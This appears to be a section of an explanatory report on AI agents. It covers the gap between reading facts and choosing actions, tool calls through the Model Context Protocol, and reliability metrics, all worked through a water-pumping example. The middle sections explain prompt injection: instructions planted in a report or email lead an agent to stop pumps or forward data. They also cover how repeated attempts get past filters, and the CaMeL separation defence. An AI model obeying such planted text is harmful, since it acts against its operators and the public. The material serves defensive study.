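Right answers followed by a wrong action show a failure to decide only if the answers were enough to determine the action. Take a group S of states in which all the factual questions have the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in state s. The questions are sufficient for that group if

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S,

meaning that at least one action is right in every state of the group. Suppose the questions cover only whether pump 1 is worn and whether pump 2 is running. Pump 2 may be off but ready, in which case the agent should start it, or off and dismantled, in which case it should hire a temporary pump. The answers are the same in both cases and no action is right in both, so an agent that answers correctly and then chooses wrongly may simply have missed a fact that nobody asked about.

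Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states that pass this test, half about a household robot and half about refunds. Each has four rules in order of priority and a default action. A version for the pumping station might read:

1. If pump 2 is dismantled, hire a temporary pump.
2. If the pressure is low, start pump 2.
3. If pump 1 is vibrating, book a service.
4. If a filter is blocked, clean it.
5. Otherwise, do nothing.

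The log establishes the four facts that the rules depend on and four irrelevant ones. Suppose it shows that pump 2 is dismantled, pump 1 is vibrating and the gate is unlocked. The right action is to hire a pump. An agent that books a service has skipped a higher-priority rule, and one that locks the gate has acted on a true fact that no rule mentions.

The systems answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. Several also made perfect or nearly perfect choices when they received only the facts and the rules. But when they had to both find the facts in the log and apply the rules, their accuracy dropped by 20 to 45 percentage points.

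| System | Right action from the log | From the facts alone | From the log plus its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| JEV | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 100% | 82.7% |

The last column shows the results after Li and colleagues collected a system's answers to the factual questions and added them to the log. The systems gained no outside information, yet the fast ones recovered 14 to 28 points. Using ordinary code to choose the action worked better still. Because the rules are explicit, a short program can take the model's answers, go down the list and return the first action that applies. The program chose the right action in 99.6% of states with JEV's answers and 98.7% with Qwen3.8-27B's. With Clef's answers it scored 100%, although Clef itself had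 chosen correctly from the log in only about 59% of states.

This is much stronger evidence for a knowing-doing gap than the headline figure, since the systems had every fact they needed and a program could derive the right action from their own answers. The gap isn't universal, though. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in 99.1% of states directly from the log, and four other fast systems scored between 95% and 98%.

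The causes also varied. In half of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a higher-priority rule, and in another 41% it acted on an irrelevant fact. Rewording the log made no difference to JEV's accuracy, and moving the important evidence to the end helped only partly. Summarizing the relevant facts in one place raised its accuracy to 97.4%, while summarizing the irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%. For Clef, removing the irrelevant facts from the log raised accuracy by 33 points.

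GPT-6.1 Sol, the reasoning model, had the opposite problem. On the states best designed to isolate the knowing-doing gap, its errors came mostly from misreading the log, whereas the headline figure suggests that it mostly read correctly and chose badly. It had answered all four relevant questions correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. Adding its own answers to the log hardly helped, because they repeated its misreadings.

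### When the next subgoal is missing

Few real tasks come with a numbered list of rules. On 2,783 of the original states, giving a system the correct answers to the factual questions raised most fast systems' accuracy by only 3 to 7 points. Giving a system its own answers helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. JEV's own answers fixed about a third of the cases in which it had read the state correctly but acted wrongly, but they also made some right choices wrong, for a net gain of 2 points.

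Li and colleagues then gave JEV all the information a planner would need in 644 household states, such as where the agent had last seen each object it needed. This raised JEV's accuracy by 5 points, from 71.6%. Stating the next subgoal, an intermediate step such as fetching or heating an object, raised it by 16 points. With both, JEV chose correctly in 92.9% of states. They conclude that JEV's remaining errors on these tasks are failures of planning.

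However, the comparison favours the subgoal because stating it reveals part of the answer. Li and colleagues worked out the correct subgoal by sorting the correct actions into types, so stating it eliminates every option of another type. When JEV had to supply the subgoal itself, it was right in 66.8% of states, and adding its own facts and subgoal to the log gained only 6 points. In 37% of its original errors, JEV answered correctly about every fact and the subgoal when asked about them separately.

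Other systems gained less from the subgoal. Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B improved by about 6 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already right in 95.3% of these states, improved by almost nothing. Extra facts could also lower accuracy. A summary that listed the places the agent hadn't searched cut Gemma's accuracy from 66% to 34% in states where the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another. Gemma tended to keep searching instead of fetching the object it had already found.

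### What reasoning before acting changes

Goel and colleagues used probes to detect corrupted arithmetic inside a network. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to compare an agent's moves with its internal information. The agent, a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. For each of 3,194 decisions, the probes turned the network's activity into a "belief", which assigns a probability q(s) to every state s the agent might be in. A second model used the agent's moves to estimate the value g that the agent appeared to place on each state.

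If T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to, the belief-action gap is

R = maxₐ′ Σ q(s) g(T(s,a′)) − Σ q(s) g(T(s,a)).

The first term is the expected value of the best available move, and the second is the expected value of the move the agent made. This is like comparing servicing a pump with leaving it alone, except that the probabilities and values are estimates of what the network represents. The difference between the terms is zero when the agent makes the move that its estimated beliefs and values favour.

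The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. But the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. In states the probes hadn't encountered in training, they identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. So if the gap did shrink, more precise beliefs about the grid were not the reason.

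The size of the fall is uncertain because the inferred values predict moves only weakly. With four possible moves, random guessing is right 25% of the time. The value model correctly predicted 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after. Okcu and colleagues fitted a separate value model for each condition, so part of the improvement may come from the second model fitting better.

In another experiment, which doesn't depend on these values, they interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The preference changed 682 times, but the correctness of the model's answers to six questions about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases. So the model usually changed its choice without correcting or forgetting any of the facts the questions covered.

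The written reasoning still strongly influenced the move. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into it claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than a tenth of cases. Reasoning can therefore help a model act on its information, but a bad sentence in the reasoning can also change the action.

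Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, studied a narrower kind of knowledge, knowing whether a task requires a tool. Of their 1,076 tasks, 310 required tools, for instance to fetch live data. Another 398, such as translations and summaries, required none, and the rest were mixed. Each of 18 models first listed the tools it would need, without using any, and then, separately, carried out the task with tools available.

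In tasks where a tool was necessary, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning correctly judged that it needed one but then used the wrong tools, or none, in 43.9% of cases. The reasoning version did this in only 4.3%.

In tasks that required no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed none 45% of the time with reasoning, up from 29% without it. But the share of these tasks it completed without calling a tool fell from 23% to 14%. With reasoning, it recognised that no tool was necessary but called one anyway in 42% of the tasks, up from 23% without it.

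These unnecessary calls rarely spoiled the result, since Claude with reasoning still passed 96% of the tasks. Language models generated the tasks and labelled most of the tools, and whether a task "needs" a tool is partly a matter of opinion. An unnecessary call to a translation service wastes a little time and money, but one to a tool that orders spare parts would cost more.

### Comparing the remedies

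Training on outcomes changes the model itself, so it can help where nobody can write down the rules. In noughts and crosses, reinforcement learning raised the smallest Gemma 2 model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, the trained model scored only 0.45, so training didn't make up for the missing information. Schmied and colleagues also trained models to imitate expert play, which brought the bandit results close to those of the UCB rule. But training needs either a reward or an expert to copy, and a model rewarded for the share of serviced pumps that survive would get better at servicing the wrong pumps.

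More reasoning requires no new training, but it takes time and money. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 88.4% of states, 7 percentage points more than the best fast system and 12 more than JEV, at about 73 times JEV's cost. More reasoning suits decisions that are rare or have serious consequences if wrong. *From Knowing to Acting* suggests that it won't reliably stop an agent from taking unnecessary actions.

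Asking the model to choose again only in doubtful cases takes fewer requests. On the states with explicit rules, JEV reached 93.2% when it chose again only if its confidence in its first choice was below 70%. It saw its own factual answers when choosing again, and needed a second request in 38% of states. The method depends on calibration. Gemma's average confidence across the benchmark was 98%, but it was right only 79% of the time, so the same threshold would rarely have triggered a second request.

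Stating the next subgoal helps in open-ended tasks if something other than the fast model can work it out. For the pumps, a classical planner could supply the next subgoal, getting pump 2 running, and the fast model would choose the command. This approach depends on the quality of the planner's description of the station, and it doesn't help with cases like the 37% of JEV's errors in which the model had already identified the subgoal.

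Letting code derive the action gave the best results on the states with explicit rules, but the action then depends entirely on the model getting the facts right. If a model answers each of four questions correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four answers will be right 96% of the time. At 95% per question, that falls to 81%. In Wu's design, described earlier, fixed code calculates the values, but here the language model supplies them, so the code will act on any misreading.

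For the agent that stopped pump 1 while pump 2 was off, the code only has to enforce the precondition from the planning example, that the other pump is running. It can read this from the pump controller's running signal instead of relying on the language model. The company can then reserve the model for the parts of the log that no sensor covers, such as a fitter's note that pump 2 starts but sounds rough.

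## Carrying out actions through software tools

When an agent correctly concludes that pump 1 is worn, chooses a service and picks Tuesday for it, the language model has only produced text. Nothing has changed yet at the pumping station or in the contractor's diary. A tool call uses that text to act outside the model and returns the result to the model as new text.

### From a line of text to a booking

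Suppose the contractor takes bookings through a tool named "book_service". A booking goes through six steps:

1. The harness, the program around the model, asks which tools are available and adds the list to the text the model reads. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the values the tool needs and the type of each.
2. The model writes a call: book_service, with pump 1, the date 2026-10-20 and a cost limit of 8,000.
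3. A program compares the call with the schema. It would reject a call with no date, or one that gave the pump as "the noisy one".
4. The contractor's system checks which account's credentials came with the call and whether that account may make bookings.
5. The tool runs, and the contractor's diary changes. Until this point, nothing outside the agent was different.
6. The tool returns a booking number or an error message, which the harness passes back to the model.

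Step 3 tests only the form of the call, so a correctly formed request to service pump 3 goes through even though the pump is in good condition. The contractor's system can't catch the mistake either, because it receives only a valid order from the water company's account. The order looks the same whether an engineer wrote it, the agent wrote it, or an outsider tricked the agent into writing it.

### The Model Context Protocol

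AI agents can use software tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from November 2024. Without a standard, every agent needs its own connector to every service, so five agents and twenty services could require 100 connectors. With MCP, they require 25 programs, one server for each service and one client for each agent. The server offers the service's tools in a standard form, and the client lists and calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits for building these programs, four times as many as at the start of the year.

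The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model itself can find a tool and decide to call it. It also separates two kinds of error. A protocol error indicates a malformed request, which a model can rarely fix. A tool execution error describes the problem so that the model can adjust its request. For example, if no fitter is free on 20 October, the model can try the 21st. Text from a tool is therefore meant to influence what the agent does next.

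The protocol has had no sessions since its July 2026 version, so a server can't rely on the connection to link one call to the next. If a booking takes several calls, the server can return a handle, such as a draft order number, which the model has to copy into each later call. According to the specification, a handle is only an identifier. Where users log in, the server should check the account's rights on every call, because otherwise anyone who learned the number could change the order.

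Servers must also check all inputs and control access. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call, so developers can leave this out. It tells clients not to trust a tool's description of its behaviour unless they trust the server, because a tool described as read-only could still change data.

### Perception, reasoning and action

*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2025, sorts AI agents' tools by purpose. It followed a workshop with about 140 experts.

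| Purpose | What the tools do | NIST's examples | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read the environment | Internal databases, internet search, monitoring | Fetch last night's vibration readings |
| Reasoning | Help the model plan, calculate or remember | Path-finding models, calculators, memory | Work out the energy used per cubic metre |
| Action | Affect the environment directly | Logging in, running code, calendars, robotic arms, phone calls | Book a service, stop a pump |

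NIST separates analysis from action slightly differently from this report. It lists a code interpreter under action even if it runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which it can't affect other systems. By the definition in the first section, an agent that uses such an interpreter to add up a column of figures is still analysing, because it changes nothing outside itself. A count of actions that uses NIST's categories may therefore include some analysis.

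### Counting the public tools

Most tool calls leave no public trace, so nobody can directly count how often agents act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) instead counted the tools that developers publish. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unused entries and pages that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action. People with degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time. Stein could also get monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers from the two main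 registries of software packages.

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are general-purpose: they work in an open environment such as the web, not just with one service. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. By contrast, 95% of the downloaded perception tools worked in a restricted setting, such as one company's database.

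The UK AI Security Institute's blog post *How are AI Agents used?* gives the starting share as 24%, not 27%. Neither document explains the difference, but the share more than doubled on either figure. Other figures also differ slightly. For example, the post finds signs of AI assistance in the code of 29% of servers, while the paper finds them in 28%. The post most likely used a slightly different run of the data.

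Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads. Stein also matched action tools to occupations and judged the stakes using a US survey of how much workers' decisions affect others. Most of the tools supported work with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tended to do the less critical parts of the work, for instance processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions.

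Finance was the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicted. The paper reports that servers able to make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the blog post gives an increase from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026. Many of the newer servers handle cryptocurrency, and the holder may be unable to recover a transfer. But payment servers multiplied by about 34 while the total number of public tools multiplied by about 36, so the figures don't show that developers were turning towards payments in particular.

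### What a download reveals

Download counts measure how often a server is installed, which can differ widely from how often it is used. A developer who sets up a coding agent on ten new machines may download the same server ten times and never call it. A company that connects to a server over the internet may call it all day without downloading anything. Stein warns that the download data may mostly show which tools developers try out. The data also overstate the dominance of software work, since IT tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of the uses recorded on Smithery, which include calls to remote servers.

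The 65% depends on another assumption. The registries count downloads per server, so Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on that server. If a browser server has 20 tools that click and type and five that read, one download adds 20 uses to action and five to perception, even if the agent only reads pages. Popular servers dominate the result because, at one of the two registries, 13 servers account for 79% of all downloads. Counting each published tool once instead puts action tools at 36% and perception tools at 51%.

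The count leaves out private tools. If the water company wrote a server for its own pumps, it probably wouldn't publish it, so the count would miss a tool that can stop the town's water. General-purpose tools also make actions hard to count, because an agent with a browser can pay a bill without a payment tool. So the number of payment servers is a poor guide to how many agents can spend money.

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a later study by the AI company Cohere, applied a stricter test to a larger set of tools. It collected 696,291 tools from seven public directories in May 2026 and assessed whether each could carry out a complete task from a US database of occupations. Only 2.6% could. Many of the others do a small part of such a task. A tool that changes one field in a maintenance record, for example, is an action tool in Stein's sense but would fail Cohere's test. The rise of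 action tools therefore doesn't mean that agents have taken over complete tasks. Cohere's data also leave out private tools and contain no record of use.

Together, the two counts show that developers have built many ways for agents to act, though neither measures how often agents do so. Giving agents these ways to act changes the risk of letting them read material.

### Why reading becomes riskier

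False data can mislead both an analyst and an agent, but text creates another problem because it can contain instructions as well as facts. A language model receives the engineer's request, the list of tools and the contractor's report as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify which instructions to follow.

In prompt injection, someone places text in the data an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a contractor's report contains an instruction addressed to any software that reads it. An agent that can only summarise might produce a misleading summary, which an engineer could check against the report. If the agent can also send email and stop pumps, it might follow an instruction to do either. The person who wrote the instruction doesn't need a password or access to the company's network, because the agent acts with its own credentials.

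The attack is older than agents, as Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes, but it does more damage when the system can act. The forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that make an agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. A compromised tool can also deliver the attack, because its output goes straight into the text the model reads. An agent that saves such text in its memory may act on it long after the original document is gone. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking information or transferring cryptocurrency.

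The forum recommends that agents in higher-risk uses never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If any one of these is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal data, but other kinds of harm remain possible. For example, if an agent reads contractors' emails and can stop a water pump, an instruction planted in an email could cause it to cut off the water, even if the agent has no private data and no outgoing channel.

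A second NIST table is more useful for assessing that danger. It classifies agents by what they may change and whether they work with trusted material.

| | Read only | Limited changes | Broad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted material | Answering questions from a company's own documents | Using one application | Writing code in a trusted project |
| Untrusted material | Researching on the open web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

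Risk increases towards the bottom right. The downloads in Stein's study moved in the same direction, towards tools that operate browsers and computers.

### Filters and their limits

Developers can train a model to give outside text less weight than its user's instructions, or add a classifier that looks for signs of an attack. These defences lower an attacker's chance of success but don't eliminate it. If each malicious message has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who sends 300 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that works well against occasional attacks may therefore fail against a persistent attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

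*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an ordinary sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent email out sensitive data. The sandbox restricts which tools the agent can use, but it doesn't separate legitimate messages from those that leak data.

### Separating the reader from the planner

A more fundamental defence is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides which tools to call. Willison proposed a pattern with two language models, in which a planning model sees the user's request but not the outside data, and a reading model handles that data but can't call tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works.

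Suppose an engineer asks the agent to send last month's readings for pump 1 to the address in the contractor's latest report. The planning model turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language. In ordinary words, the program is:

1. Fetch the contractor's latest report.
2. Have the reading model extract the email address.
3. Fetch last month's readings for pump 1.
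4. Send the readings to that address.

An interpreter, a conventional program, then runs these lines and makes the tool calls. If the report contains an instruction for the agent to stop pump 2, the reading model may treat it as genuine, but its answer goes into a variable called "address" and never reaches the planning model. Pump 2 keeps running because the plan has no line that stops a pump.

Separation alone doesn't protect the values in the plan. If the report gave an attacker's address, all four lines would run as planned and the readings would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address is labelled "from the contractor's report", and the label on the readings allows only the company's staff and the contractor's known addresses to receive them. Before running line 4, the interpreter checks the call, the values and their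 labels against a policy, which returns "allow" or "deny". The attacker's address isn't among the permitted readers, so the interpreter doesn't send the message.

Fixed code makes this decision, so wording that fools a language model doesn't affect it. The Frontier Model Forum calls the resulting guarantees deterministic, but they are only as good as the policies. If somebody at the water company had marked the readings as public, the interpreter would have sent them to anyone.

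CaMeL also doesn't ensure that a report is true. Suppose the engineer had asked the agent to book a service if the report lists the bearing as worn. The plan then covers both possibilities, and the contractor can get a booking by writing that the bearing is worn. CaMeL limits the attacker to outcomes the plan already allows, rather than everything the agent's tools can do, and in this respect it reduces an injected instruction to the older problem of false data.

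Python weakens the guarantee because a program written in it can change the type of a value while running, or jump to another part of the code after an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that such features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events, so that a program can verify a plan before the plan runs. It also covers liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens. These ordering and liveness conditions resemble the invariant and transient goals that Sifakis wanted planners to respect.

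### What the separation costs

The planning model has to write its program before anyone knows what the data contain, so it can't prepare for a request such as "read the contractor's email and do what it asks", where the steps are in the email. This is an ordinary request, but it is also what an attacker wants the assistant to do, so no design can allow it freely and still keep outside text from choosing the actions. The policies can also block legitimate work. If the contractor really had moved to a new address, the interpreter would still have blocked sending the readings until somebody updated the list. Wu's fixed question templates have a similar drawback.

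The Frontier Model Forum does not report how many attacks CaMeL stops or how many useful tasks it prevents. A company can measure both by running its own tasks with and without CaMeL. Runs without planted instructions show the share of ordinary tasks each setup completes, and runs with planted instructions show the share of attacks that succeed against each.

Whether protection is worth the lost tasks depends on how much damage the agent can do. In a made-up example, each completed task saves the water company 10 in staff time, and the protected agent completes 15 fewer tasks in every 100, so protection costs an average of 1.5 per task. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and the unprotected agent obeys half of these attacks while the protected agent obeys none. Protection then saves money if a successful attack causes more than 30,000 in damage, since 1.5 / (0.0001 × 0.5) = 30,000.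 It is therefore worthwhile for an agent that can cut off the water, at 60,000 an outage, but not for one that can at worst book a needless service for 8,000.

The frequency of attacks is the least certain number in this calculation. The company can use its records to estimate how often pumps wear out, but an attacker who finds that a planted sentence works can send it again the next day.

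## Reliability over repeated and long tasks

Even without an attacker, an agent can cut off the water by failing at a job it has done correctly before. Suppose the water company's agent handles pump changeovers, in which it starts pump 2, stops pump 1 for a service and restarts pump 1 afterwards. In tests, it gets nine out of ten changeovers right. If it only drafted instructions for an engineer to read, that average would be good enough to save some time. Once it operates the pumps itself, the company also needs to know how often it completes a whole series of jobs without a failure, whether anyone can tell which job will fail, and how much damage a failure does.

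### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Researchers use two measures of how it does over k tries:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that it succeeds at least once;
- pass^k = pᵏ, the probability that it succeeds every time.

At 90% per try, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%.

Pass@k suits work in which failures do no harm and a checker can identify a successful attempt. For example, a language model can draft eight plans and a checker can discard the bad ones. Without a good checker, extra attempts help less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a test of ten agents in which more attempts didn't reliably improve the results, partly because the agents couldn't reliably tell which attempt had solved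 the task. Pass^k suits the changeovers, because seven successful ones don't recover the water lost in an eighth that fails.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ greatly in reliability. Suppose the company has ten stations, and agent A succeeds 90% of the time at each one, while agent B always succeeds at nine and always fails at the tenth. Both average 90%, but at a station picked at random, the chance of eight successes in a row is 43% for A and 90% for B. The company can make B safe by giving the tenth station to an engineer, but it can't do the same for A, which sometimes fails at every station. To tell the two apart, testers have to run each task several times, as Yao and colleagues did in 2024 when they used pass^k with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

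According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the model's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it gets the same questions right every time, to 91%, if every question is equally hard for it.

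### How errors add up within one task

A single long job has the same problem, because every step is another chance to fail. Suppose a full overhaul of a station takes the agent 50 steps, it gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the job. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.2% per step and the job succeeds 90% of the time, even though the agent still makes one mistake per job on average. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar in real models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

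An error can be repaired only if somebody can undo it. If one mistake in five is irreversible, such as one that causes an outage, and the agent repairs nine in ten of the others, the job succeeds about 76% of the time.

These calculations assume that every step has the same error rate and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for real agents, so the actual completion rate can be higher or lower than the calculated one. Suppose half the stations are simple enough that the agent makes no errors there, and at the other half it makes an error in 4% of steps. The average error rate is still 2%, but the agent now completes 56% of the jobs instead of 36%.

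Agents can also get worse as a task goes on. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of long software tasks in which agents increasingly reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries. If an agent's error rate climbed steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the 50th and 5% at the 100th, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error would be about 36%, the same as with a constant 2% rate. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error would be about 5%, compared with 13% at the constant rate.

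Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would predict, and they suggest this may be because agents have limited ability to undo an early mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 36% figure is already based on the assumption that the agent never undoes a mistake. For success to fall faster than that, the error rate must rise even in runs that have gone well so far, for instance because the record the model has to read keeps growing.

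The repair rate is just as uncertain, because an agent that checks its own work may repeat the misreading that caused the error, as GPT-6.1 Sol did when given its own answers again.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (published at ICML, a machine-learning conference), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure reliability separately from average success. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people to define four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics for them.

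| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how bad are the violations? | Compliance, severity of harm |

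To measure outcome consistency, testers run each of T tasks several times and calculate the success rate p̂ₜ for each one. The score is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task adds the most to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and nothing if it succeeds half the time. With their true success rates, agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. An agent that always failed at every station would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate.

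Two other metrics compare the actions the agent took in different runs. One compares the mix of actions, and the other compares their order. Suppose that in one run the agent starts pump 2 before stopping pump 1, and in another it takes the same four steps but stops pump 1 first, which interrupts the town's water supply. The first metric gives 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second counts the edits needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two edits on a list of four give 0.5.

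The robustness metrics are ratios. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 60% with reworded ones scores 0.75, and no agent can score above 1. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into one overall score but report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

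Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 verified tasks from τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

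Even with random sampling of text turned off in the models that allowed it, runs still differed, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers vary from run to run. The water company therefore can't make an agent repeatable just by changing a setting.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to pick similar actions each time but carry them out in a different order, which is the dangerous kind of variation for the pumps.

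Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the request was a bigger problem. Several models clearly lost accuracy on GAIA, though most of the newest models lost little on τ-bench. A reworded request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, while on GAIA it may lead the agent to run a different search. The newest models also broke the fewest rules in τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

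These findings don't necessarily conflict with METR's, because the two groups use "reliability" differently. METR credits reliability for much of the progress on long tasks, meaning that models make fewer mistakes and recover from more of them, which raises average success. Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability metrics so that a rise in average success wouldn't automatically raise the scores.

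### When an agent's confidence is useful

A company could let an agent act alone when it is confident and call an engineer when it isn't. This requires both calibration, which means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which means that it is more confident about the jobs it gets right than about the ones it gets wrong. The two agents below both complete 70 of 100 jobs.

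| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in jobs it gets right | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in jobs it gets wrong | 70% | 85% |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score, as the study calculates it | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use its confidence to choose which jobs to check. Checking every job where Agent D's confidence is below 90% would catch all 30 failures, even though Agent D is far too confident.

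The Brier score combines both qualities in the formula 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², where T is the number of jobs, cᵢ is the agent's confidence in job i, and yᵢ is 1 if the job succeeded and 0 if it failed. The overall reliability score uses only this number for predictability, so it would rate agents C and D almost equally. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that gets half its jobs right and reports 50% confidence in each scores 0.75, while one that gets 90% right and reports 90% confidence in each scores 0.91.

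Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On τ-bench, though, every agent was overconfident, and the newer Claude models were the only ones to improve, though modestly. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, dropping the jobs with the lowest confidence helped most models no more than dropping jobs at random.

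### What the study can support

With only 26 verified τ-bench tasks, one more success or failure in each of the five runs moves the success rate by almost four percentage points. Five runs per task also give only a rough picture of consistency. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average for outcome consistency, not 0, because five tosses sometimes all land the same way. Each agent ran in only one harness, and both benchmarks are general tests with nothing like a pumping station, so the company can't infer its own failure rate from these results.

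GPT-4o, which is older than many of the models it graded, judged the safety violations. A review of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for open peer reviews, points out that the judge's reliability is unknown. Albayaydh and colleagues report that people confirmed only 68.8% of the failures flagged by an automatic judge in another benchmark, ToolEmu. That was a different judge and an older test, but it shows how large the error can be. The finding that newer models break fewer rules is probably more reliable than any exact violation rate, provided that GPT-4o made similar mistakes with old and new models.

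The reviewer also objects that the overall score weights every dimension equally, whatever the agent is used for. The order of actions and the cost of computing both count towards consistency, but the water company would care much more about the order. The confidence figures came from asking each agent to rate itself after the task, and the wording of the question could have changed the answers. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most customers of commercial models cannot get a confidence estimate any other way. For these customers, the weak discrimination is the relevant result even if the network contains better information.

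### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

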